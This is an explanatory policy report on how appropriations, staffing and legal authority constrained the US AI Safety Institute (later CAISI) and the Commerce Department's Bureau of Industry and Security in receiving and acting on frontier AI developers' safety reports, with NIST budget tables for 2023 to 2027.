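# Underfunding of the US AI Safety Institute and Commerce offices as a limit on frontier AI oversight

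## What the 2023 order asked the Commerce Department to do

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on their risks. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was responsible for collecting confidential reports from the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Both offices took up this work because of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The institute has operated since June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). How much either office could do depended on money and staff, which an executive order cannot provide.

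### Reports and guidance, but no licences

The order covered workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI as well as frontier models. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. For developers of the largest models, Biden relied mainly on having companies tell the government what they were building and having the government publish guidance on how to build and test it safely.

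Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from every company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a very large, broadly trained model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards against such uses. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

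When BIS proposed a standing reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

Nothing in section 4.2 made a company wait for permission. Under a licensing system an official can stop a training run or a release until the developer meets some condition. Under Biden's order the developer owed the government information, and having sent it, could carry on. The White House observed the same limit in its AI order of 2026, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, widens voluntary oversight of advanced models and stops short of licences or advance clearance. (The Congressional Research Service, or CRS, is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

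Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. To require the reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President demand information from companies to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. Richards adds that governing by order has a weakness, since a later President can generally revoke any order he disagrees with.

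### A standards agency and an export-control agency

NIST works on measurement and technical standards. It does not regulate, and companies may take up its AI guidance or ignore it. Section 4.1 of the order gave it 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to do several things:

- extend its existing guides on AI risk and on secure software to cover generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content;
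- start work on benchmarks for measuring dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- write procedures for red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things;
- help to make test environments available, together with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

Other sections added work on AI-generated content and international standards. By December 2023, NIST was asking the public for information to help carry out these assignments (NIST, 2023).

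Commerce announced the institute in November 2023 to do much of this work. In *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the U.S. Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the order, as its first director. Kelly made the tasks Biden had assigned to NIST her top priority. In a later release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the department added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to design and run tests of frontier models. That was a larger job than the one in section 4.1, which covers guidance and facilities to help developers test their own models and does not instruct NIST to test them itself.

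BIS runs export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. Its authority to collect AI reports comes from the Defense Production Act. According to the Federal Register notice, Congress gave the power to the President in that Act, an earlier executive order passed it to Commerce, and Commerce passed it to BIS. The bureau had long used this power to survey industries at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and others. Most of those surveys include questions about employment, supply chains, production and finances, and one of their purposes is to show where American manufacturing capability is shrinking. BIS planned to collect the AI reports through the same survey programme. This meant it did not have to create a new legal and administrative process, but the programme did not provide staff who could judge whether a model's red-team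 results were alarming.

The reporting requirement also depended on NIST's guidance, because developers were to report how their models had performed in red-team tests based on it. But the reports were due to begin by 28 January 2024, six months before the guidance was due. Until NIST produced the guidance, the order required companies to describe whatever tests they had run themselves on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers. BIS would therefore receive its first results before the government had settled how companies should produce them, and its staff would have to compare one company's answers with another's themselves.

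The Secretary of Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to tell the department about foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends its first mandatory survey to AI developers |
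| February to April 2024 | Commerce names the institute's leaders; the institute receives its first money, up to $10 million for the fiscal year |
| August 2024 | The institute signs agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes a proposed rule that would make the reports quarterly |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames the institute CAISI |

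### Where the money has to come from

An appropriation is permission, given by Congress in a law, to spend a set sum of public money for a particular purpose and period, often a single fiscal year (1 October to 30 September). No money may leave the Treasury without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (2020) explains that officials who commit more than Congress has granted break the Antideficiency Act, and can be fined or imprisoned if they do so wilfully. Agencies normally cannot spend the fees they collect either, because that money goes to the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise. The Secretary of Commerce therefore could not hire model testers before Congress provided the money, or charge developers for tests and spend the proceeds, unless a law allowed it.

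The closing provisions of Biden's order make all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations". A President can loosen hiring rules on his own, and in section 10 Biden told the government's personnel office to consider faster appointments and to issue guidance on incentive pay for AI specialists. These measures make posts easier to fill but do not provide the money for them.

The President's role in funding is to send Congress a budget request each year, setting out what he would like it to appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) calls the request a set of recommendations that Congress is not required to adopt. Work on a request begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, and agencies usually send their figures to the White House budget office 13 months before that year starts.

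The ordinary route for requesting money was closed when the 2023 order's 90-day and 270-day deadlines began to run. Biden signed the order at the end of the first month of fiscal year 2024, long after he had sent Congress his request for that year. On the usual calendar, agencies had also just submitted their figures for fiscal year 2025, although the White House could still add to them in its autumn review. The first request that Commerce could have built around the order from the start was for fiscal year 2026, due in February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked the order. Early money was still possible, because a President can amend a request or ask for a supplement in the middle of a year.

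That left the agencies with the money they already had. Reprogramming means moving funds from one purpose to another within the same account. Riccard and Fiorentino (2023) note in *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* that agencies may generally do this unless a statute restricts them. Congress often requires advance notice when the shift would create a new programme or reorganise an office. Moving money between accounts, such as from NIST's to BIS's, is a transfer, which requires specific permission in law. Reprogramming is quick by federal standards, but it doesn't increase an agency's total funding, so any money NIST moved to AI safety this way came from its other work.

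When Congress has not agreed a new budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* notes that agencies typically may not use the money for new activities that had no funding the year before. A young office can be held at a level nobody chose for it, because its previous year may have lasted only a few months and been paid for out of other budgets. Congress funded agencies through continuing resolutions for all of fiscal year 2025. The final one, of 15 March 2025, is the only full-year resolution since 2000 to cover all twelve regular spending bills, according to the table in the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions*.

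### Capacity and authority

An office that receives a worrying report can fail to act on it because it lacks capacity or authority. Capacity is the money, staff, skills, computers and secure systems that an office needs to analyse information and respond to it. Authority is the legal power to compel something, such as a report, a change to a model or a delay of its release. People often conflate the two when they call an agency weak, but the remedies differ. Congress can provide capacity by appropriating money. Authority over a private company requires a statute, or an executive order that rests on one, however large the agency's budget is.

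BIS could compel companies to hand over information, but the institute had no power to compel anything. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the American, British and Japanese institutes as technical bodies and lists their lack of regulatory powers among their defining features. The US institute could see a model before its release only if the developer agreed, so the agreements of August 2024 mattered to it. Section 4.2 let Commerce require information from developers but gave neither office a way to delay or block a model's release.

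More money would have let the institute run more tests and let BIS hire people who understood the answers it received, but it would not have let either of them stop a release. Funding does affect how useful authority is, since an office can make little use of a power to question companies if nobody there knows what to ask. But an office can also lose authority while keeping its capacity. Trump's revocation cancelled the instruction to collect the reports in a single day, without repealing the Defense Production Act or dismissing anyone at BIS.

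One argument about the 2023 order is that the Commerce offices were too short of money, staff and technical means to have used developers' reports, even if every company had disclosed everything. If that is right, a stricter duty to report would have made little difference to what the government did.

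## How a developer's report would have become a government decision

The rule BIS proposed in September 2024 covers in detail how a developer would report. BIS wrote much less about what its staff would do with the reports, though that work would have required more skill, equipment and legal permission than collecting them.

### What the companies would have sent

On the 15th of each January, April, July and October, a company would have had to e-mail BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. According to the Federal Register notice, the same duty applied to anyone acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) notes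 that Biden's order had set the link speed at 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical peak would pass the training threshold in about 12 days, but real clusters run well below their peak and would take longer. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The e-mail was only a notice. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

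- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protected them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve the results;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

BIS named four dangers that the red-team results should address. A model might make it easier for people outside any government to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. It might find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. The other two were the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

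A company had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one if BIS asked. BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions, reading the answers or telling another office about them. The quarterly calendar added further delay. Suppose a company answered its April questions in mid-May and finished a red-team test a week later. Unless BIS asked again, the company could wait to report the result until it answered the July questions, in mid-August or later. It could release the model in the meantime.

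BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies, the most it thought were above the thresholds. It gave no separate figure for the cost to the government. It intended to collect the reports under an existing paperwork approval that covers its industry surveys, and it saw no need to change the cost estimates behind that approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2019 filing in support of the approval, puts the government's cost at $361,820 a year, which would pay for four full-time employees and their overheads. BIS may have revised the figure when it renewed the approval in 2022. A single survey can cost more than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* puts the cost of one 2022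 survey at about $1.26 million, most of it for "compliance support".

| Survey | Companies | Hours per company | Total company hours | Yearly cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports (2024 proposal) | 0 to 15 | 333 or more | 5,000 | No separate estimate |
| All BIS industry surveys (2019 estimate) | 28,000 | 11 | 308,000 | $361,820 |
| Microelectronics survey (2022) | 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 | About $1.26 million |

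These figures are paperwork estimates, not staffing plans, so BIS could have put more people on the AI reports than they imply. But the reports would also have been harder to read than BIS's usual surveys, which typically use a spreadsheet with drop-down answers. BIS kept open-ended questions to a minimum because it found them slow and "low-yield", and red-team results consist almost entirely of open-ended answers. BIS also typically took 12 to 18 months to deliver a finished study after an agency asked for one, and four to six more rounds of AI reports would have come in by then.

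### From receipt to action

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a government office needs before it can use such reports. The office must keep the information safe, understand it well enough to draw conclusions, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. The paper is a proposal and doesn't measure any office against these conditions. Its authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models. They named both BIS and the institute as possible recipients but did not divide the work between them, and they expected governments to need considerable time and talent to build these abilities.

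The first step was receiving and storing the answers, which was BIS's job. This takes staff to log the files and chase missing answers, and computer systems that keep intruders out and record who has opened each file. BIS already had the legal basis in the Defense Production Act, but storage was harder because a description of how a company guards its model weights would also help anyone trying to steal them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" in its notice and asked the public how to collect and store it. An office can fail at this step by leaking the files or by restricting them so tightly that nobody who understands them can read them.

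Someone who knows how such tests work and where they mislead then has to read the answers. A result about biological weapons needs a reader with laboratory experience of pathogens, and a result about exploits needs a security researcher. An analyst used to BIS's ordinary industry surveys is likely to accept a company's summary of a red-team test because nothing in it looks odd. The work requires little equipment. The institute was the natural place to find qualified readers, though anyone from outside BIS would need permission to see the file.

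A company can also misreport, by mistake or on purpose, so the office has to check what it reads. BIS had the legal powers to do this. Its survey regulations let it inspect a company's records and premises, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. To use these powers well, though, an official has to know which test logs to ask for and how to compare them with the summary, which takes the same expertise as reading the summary. BIS's check for incomplete answers would catch a question left blank, but not a weak test that made a capable model look harmless. Kolt and colleagues add that some developers may avoid rigorous tests if they know they will have to disclose the results.

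Where documents can't settle a doubt, the office has to repeat the test. The testers need access to the model, preferably including a version without its safeguards. They also need computing power, test questions the developer has not trained the model on, and specialists to grade the answers. This was the institute's job, and it could do it only with the developer's agreement. BIS has the power to inspect a company's "premises or property", but the regulations do not mention running tests on a company's product, and BIS did not propose to do so. A repeated test can also give false reassurance, for instance if the testers have a few days with the model and a determined attacker would have months.

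A sound test result shows what a model did under certain conditions, but the risk also depends on who might misuse the model, what else they would need and how well the safeguards hold. To judge that risk, an office needs biologists, security specialists and people with access to intelligence about hostile groups, which requires security clearances and classified computer systems. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients for reports in their own fields. An office also needs a standard to judge by. BIS's proposed definition of a dual-use foundation model gives as one example a model "substantially" lowering the barrier for non-experts seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. BIS did not say how large a change would count as substantial, so two competent analysts could agree on every detail of a test and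 still disagree about whether anyone had to act.

Once analysts reach a finding, they have to get it to an official who can use it. In BIS that would have been the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, and above them the Secretary of Commerce. For some findings it would have been someone at the White House or the Defense Department. Reaching these officials takes secure communications, permission to share the underlying material, and someone who can explain a technical result in a page. BIS described no such route in the proposed rule, so a finding could have waited for the next scheduled study or lost its urgency as successive offices softened the wording.

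The official's options then depended on legal authority. BIS said the reports would inform decisions such as whether to invest in defences against a dangerous capability, whether a model was secure and reliable enough for defence suppliers to use, and whether to encourage the development of particular kinds of models. Mayer Brown expected that the reports might also lead to further licensing controls, which are BIS's main line of work. The official could also warn the developer or alert other agencies, but had no power under the rule to hold back a release.

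Independence matters most at this last point. BIS conducts its industry studies partly to make American industries more competitive, and in the proposed rule it cited competitiveness as a reason for collecting the reports. A finding that embarrassed a leading American developer would have been in tension with that aim.

### What "limited" help with a pathogen could mean

A red-team report might say that a model gave limited help to people trying to acquire a dangerous pathogen. An untrained reader could not tell from that sentence whether to file the report or alert the White House. Kolt and colleagues list what a company should disclose about biological risks, and most of the items on their list can serve as questions about that sentence.

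A reader would want to know what the company compared the model with and whom the model was helping. Textbooks and search engines already give some help, so the useful measure is how much the model adds. Limited help might save a trained virologist a few weeks. The same help might make no difference to a novice, or it might get the novice past the one obstacle that would otherwise have stopped the attempt.

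"Help" could refer to very different parts of the work. The paper's list runs from general information about which agents are hazardous, through instructions for acquiring or making one, to carrying out the whole process. A model might do well at the first and fail at the last, and a company could summarise both results with one mild adjective.

The reader would also need to know which version of the model the testers used. If they used the public version, they may have measured how often it refused to answer and learned little about what it knows, so the reader would need results with the safeguards off as well. Kolt and colleagues also propose that companies describe any extra training or specialised biology tools they gave the model for the test, because either can change what it can do.

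The size of the test limits what anyone can conclude from it. Suppose ten people attempt a planning task with the model and ten others attempt it with only a search engine. Three succeed with the model and one without it. The company could honestly report either that the model gave limited help, since seven out of ten people still failed, or that it tripled the success rate. With groups this small, the difference may also be due to chance. There are 4,845 ways to pick the four people who succeeded from the 20, and in 1,410 of them at least three come from the group with the model. So if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 29 per cent of the time.

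BIS could have put all these questions to the company and required answers within seven days, but it would have needed someone on staff who knew to ask them. The order left the form of the reports open, as Kolt and colleagues point out, so one company might have volunteered the size of its groups and the version it tested while another sent only the single sentence.

### Whether BIS could show the reports to NIST

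BIS would have held the reports, while the government's new team of model testers worked at the institute. Sharing a parent department with BIS did not automatically give NIST access to its confidential files. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing or disclosing information that it deems confidential, or that a company asks it to keep confidential, unless the President finds that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defence. The power to make that finding has been delegated to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. Under its survey regulations (Federal Register, 2015), BIS deems every survey answer confidential. An official who wilfully breaks the confidentiality rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

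There is a good case that passing a report to NIST would not have counted as disclosure. When BIS studies an industry for another agency, the two choose together which companies to question. When Congress told NASA to report on the civil space industry, for example, NASA turned to BIS. COGR's *Follow Up from Zoom Meeting with BIS Representatives*, a note from an association of research universities, describes how the two agencies created a survey backed by BIS's power to compel answers. In its 2019 and 2022 paperwork filings, BIS promised companies only that it would not share their answers with any "non-government entity", except in aggregate, which leaves room for sharing inside the government. In the 2024 notice, BIS also described the reports as information that the US government as a whole needed.

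Other documents suggest more caution. In a letter for a different survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that it could not publish or disclose their answers except in aggregate, and it mentioned no exception for other agencies. A Department of Justice opinion on another law, the Export Administration Act, allowed Commerce to release confidential export information to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies if the Secretary first determined that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The opinion does not settle what section 705(d) means, but it shows that government lawyers treated a release to other agencies as needing a formal decision.

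BIS could probably have shared the reports with NIST, and the Under Secretary could have removed any doubt by making a finding under section 705(d). But the proposed rule did not mention NIST or the institute, or say when a report would go to them or which parts they would see. NIST could also have lent staff to BIS to read the files there, or the institute could have asked developers for the same test results under its voluntary agreements. An official who is unsure of the law and faces a possible prison sentence has good reason to wait for a lawyer, so someone would have had to negotiate any of these arrangements before a worrying report arrived.

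Experts outside government were harder to involve. Kolt and colleagues want independent specialists to receive information about risks and safeguards, partly because governments may lack knowledge in some fields. Because of its promise to companies, BIS could not have shown their individual answers to, say, a university virologist. Aggregate figures would have been of little use to the virologist, who would have needed the details of a particular test. With at most 15 companies in the sample, even aggregate figures might have revealed information about individual companies.

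### The survey of January 2024

BIS collected one round of answers before it proposed the quarterly system. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. That month the White House announced that Commerce had begun requiring companies to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. The law firm Mayer Brown concludes that the announcement probably referred to this survey. BIS's press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls it a "pilot survey". According to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the department received initial responses from major AI developers and from companies that supply computing power.

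The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not name those companies in the notice or the press release. It also did not disclose who read the answers, whether anyone at NIST saw them, what they contained or whether they led to any action other than the proposed rule. BIS normally treats its surveys this way. In material for another survey, it told companies that even the fact of their participation was exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The lack of published findings is therefore only weak evidence that BIS did nothing with the answers. It also means that outsiders have no documented case in which a developer's answer to BIS went through the steps from receipt to action.

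Two details in the notice suggest how far BIS had got. It was still asking the public how to store such information when it already held the survey answers, so it had not yet settled on a permanent system. And more than seven months after questioning the companies directly, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. The range may be that wide because of confidentiality. It may also be wide because the computing threshold, as BIS noted, exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If so, many of the answers would have been about plans, and BIS might have received few red-team results for models above the threshold.

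The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule, and Trump revoked the order behind it about three months later. BIS had intended to add the quarterly reporting requirement to its survey regulations as section 702.7. In July 2026, those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. BIS kept its general survey programme, and in 2025 it applied to extend the paperwork approval it had planned to use to collect the AI reports.

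## The AI Safety Institute's budget and staff

Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, its first year. NIST had to take the money from a research budget that Congress was cutting. Two years later, Congress set the same limit for the institute's successor, CAISI. But a larger appropriation would not have solved everything, since in fiscal year 2025 NIST committed only about $38 million of its $51 million for AI work of all kinds.

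### Where the first $10 million came from

On 5 January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote to the leaders of the subcommittee that funds Commerce, asking for $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Senator Young, 2024). The senators understood that NIST would use the money to hire specialists in red-team tests and in measuring what models can do, help form a joint research centre on test methods and safety, and support a consortium that would bring companies and researchers into the institute's work. They therefore expected the $10 million to pay for more than government testers. In 2024 NIST awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a cooperative research centre on AI, though it is unclear whether any of that came from the institute's allocation.

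Congress approved the figure the senators had requested. The Commerce spending act for fiscal year 2024 included "up to $10 million" for the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, welcomed it as a "down payment" that would help carry out Biden's order. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reports that Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte had requested an additional $10 million but did not get it.

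The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could have spent less on the institute without defying Congress. The money also did not increase NIST's total budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides from the office that coordinates NIST's programmes, listed it as a reprogramming of existing research funds.

Congress cut funding for NIST's research programmes by $33.3 million, from $890.5 million in fiscal year 2023 to $857.2 million in 2024. If NIST set aside the full $10 million for the institute, its other research had $847.2 million, which was $43.3 million, or about 5 per cent, less than the year before. The loss to other research may have been a little smaller, because the senators expected the institute to build on AI work already under way at NIST, and some of its money may have paid for projects that NIST would have continued anyway.

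The money also came late, because the spending act didn't become law until March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. In its first months, the institute had to rely on whatever staff and funds NIST could lend it. NIST can carry unspent research funds into the next year, so the institute didn't have to spend everything by 30 September.

### How large the cut to NIST was

People who argue that NIST is short of money often point out that Congress gave the institute $10 million while cutting NIST's overall budget. Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, puts the 2024 cut at over 10 per cent, and FedScoop puts it at nearly 12 per cent. Both figures describe NIST's total budget, which includes community projects, also known as earmarks. These are grants that members of Congress direct to named recipients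 outside the agency, so NIST cannot use the money for its own laboratories or staff.

NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary lists the projects separately. The total fell about 10 per cent with them included, from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million, and about 6 per cent without them, from $1,232.5 million to $1,157.0 million. FedScoop's higher figure may include one-time money from 2023, which NIST left out of its summary.

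| NIST budget, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| Building maintenance and repair | 130.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 |
| Total without community projects | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | 1,156.9 | 1,183.9 | 853.9 |
| Community projects | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 |
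| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 |

Including community projects in the totals makes the cut to the whole agency look larger than it was, and obscures a cut to NIST's own research within the research account. That account grew from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million in 2024 because funding for outside projects more than tripled, while funding for NIST's own research fell. The same thing happened in 2026, when Congress raised the account by $392 million but funding for NIST's own research fell by about $13 million.

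AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024) reports that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May 2024 that the agency had already responded to the 6 per cent cut by freezing hiring, reducing its number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaling back some programmes. Axios reports that the students and postdocs had been working on electric-vehicle, clinical and biological standards. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, praised the AI work but worried that such new duties might distract NIST from its core programmes.

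The institute may have kept hiring despite the freeze. The senators had expected part of the $10 million to pay for new staff, and Commerce was still announcing senior appointments there that spring. Locascio also told the committee that NIST was on track to meet all its deadlines under Biden's order. Her statement deserves some weight because she was there to ask for a bigger budget and had little reason to play down the damage. However, those deadlines were mostly for written guidance, which costs less than a standing team of model testers. She said that after the deadlines, "it will be very, very tough moving forward" unless the institute received more money.

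### NIST's buildings

More than half of the 6 per cent cut, $42.2 million out of $75.5 million, came from the budget for maintaining NIST's buildings, which were already in poor condition. In her written testimony for the May hearing, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, Locascio told Congress that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. At NIST's site in Boulder, Colorado, power failures and spikes were damaging equipment in an electronics laboratory. A radiation calibration service in Gaithersburg, Maryland, had stopped work because NIST could not control conditions in the building well enough. She cited an estimate by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that about 63 per cent of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal standards for acceptable buildings.

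In March 2024, the Washington Post had reported on the decay. Robusto cites its report and argues that if Congress continues to underfund NIST, the agency will have to choose between its employees' safety and its research.

According to Szakal, NIST's deferred repairs totaled more than $1 billion by fiscal year 2023. In 2024, NIST had $87.8 million for buildings, of which $54.6 million went to recurring annual costs, leaving $33.2 million for everything else. At that rate, NIST would have needed about 30 years to clear the backlog, even if nothing else needed repair.

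The effect on AI testing is less clear. A leaking roof can ruin a microscope, but a team that tests language models mainly needs computing power and a good network, and it can rent the computing power from a company with better buildings. The network was a problem, though, and in its 2025 request NIST asked for money to modernise its computer networks, naming AI first among the fields that needed more speed, reliability and capacity. NIST also pays for buildings and research from separate accounts, so the two compete mainly in Congress, where both depend on how much the same subcommittee is willing to give the agency.

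### Requests and outcomes after the first year

The institute's next funding came from outside NIST's appropriation. In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, announced a further $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances agencies' technology projects. According to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), the institute would use the money to create evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, and write guidance, particularly to help federal agencies adopt AI safely.

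On paper, the grant doubled the institute's first-year money. Stevens told FedScoop that she was glad of it, but that investing in AI safety "requires consistent and sufficient appropriations". A single payment can cover equipment or a contract, but keeping a scientist takes money every year. Part of the grant was also closer to a loan, since the fund expects agencies to repay some of what they receive. By the spring of 2026, the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* listed the project's repayment status as 20 per cent. NIST had committed about $6.2 million of the $10 million by then. The fund recorded no delay, so NIST may have planned to spread the spending over several years.

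Although the order came late in the budget calendar, Biden's budget request for fiscal year 2025 included an increase of $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing, including the institute. Locascio gave the figure as $50.0 million in her testimony, perhaps because she was counting some money already in the budget. Neither figure shows how much the institute would have received.

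CRA's *FY25 Appropriations Update*, from an association of computing researchers, reports that the Senate committee then proposed raising NIST's budget from $1.46 billion in 2024 to $1.53 billion, while the House proposed cutting it to $1.42 billion. Robusto calculates that the House plan was $83.5 million below Biden's request. It was also about 3 per cent below NIST's 2024 budget, a smaller cut than the 6 per cent that Axios had reported House Republicans were seeking in May. The Senate committee supported the AI increase, and Robusto praised it for funding the request in full, but the committee offered only "up to the requested levels", which again set a maximum but no minimum.

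Neither bill became law. The full-year continuing resolution of March 2025 gave NIST's own research $857.2 million, the same as in 2024, so any increase for AI had to come from another programme. By then, NIST had spent almost half the fiscal year without knowing its final budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2024) warns that late budgets and continuing resolutions can lead agencies to delay or cancel research and equipment purchases.

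According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, its AI programme had $51.0 million in fiscal year 2025 but only $38.2 million, or 75 per cent, went into obligations (binding commitments such as payroll and contracts). NIST's quantum and biotechnology programmes, which were under the same continuing resolution, committed about 97 and 98 per cent of their money.

Something specific to AI must have slowed the spending. Trump had revoked the order that shaped much of the programme, the institute had lost its director, and in June Commerce gave it a new name and purpose. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It is hard to sign long contracts or hire people when an office's purpose may change within three months. NIST gave no explanation in its submission, and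 its figures cover all its AI work, so the shortfall may have arisen largely outside the institute. NIST carried money over and expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, compared with $56.0 million in new funds.

It is also hard to tell how Commerce planned to divide its money in 2025. In *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee criticizes the department for failing to provide a substantive spending plan, although the law required one. In response, the committee reduced the department's freedom to transfer funds.

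Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut NIST as a whole to $831.9 million, a decrease of about $628 million according to NIST (2025). Congress instead appropriated $1.85 billion, including community projects. In the act's explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" was to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

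Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI but did not require it to spend any particular amount on CAISI. In a letter to House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, which makes the sum sound more secure than it was. NIST still seems to have used the full allowance. Its tables list $56.0 million for AI in 2026 and an existing CAISI budget of $11 million, both slightly above the figures in the explanatory statement. Rounding and adjustments for inflation may account for the gap.

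Congress also limited how much NIST could add to CAISI's budget mid-year. The Senate committee's bill for 2026 required 30 days' notice before an agency moved more than $500,000 or 5 per cent, whichever was less, between programmes. The committee told agencies to request such transfers only in an unforeseen emergency. Half a million dollars would pay the salaries and benefits of two specialists for a year. If a developer offered CAISI an unusually dangerous model to test at short notice, NIST could lend staff at once but would need weeks to move a large sum.

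For fiscal year 2027, Trump asked for 34 more posts at CAISI and $16.1 million more in funding, which would bring its budget to about $27 million. This is the only programme increase in NIST's submission. About $11 million of it would fund rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million would fund research and published evaluations. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four.

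As in 2024, the money for AI safety tests would come at the expense of other research. NIST's budget for fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, would fall by $52.9 million, its quantum programme by $29.5 million and its biotechnology programme by $20.4 million. The biotechnology cut may affect CAISI directly, because CAISI is supposed to use part of its increase to test for chemical and biological threats. NIST does not plan to cut any biotechnology posts, but its biologists would have about a third less money to work with.

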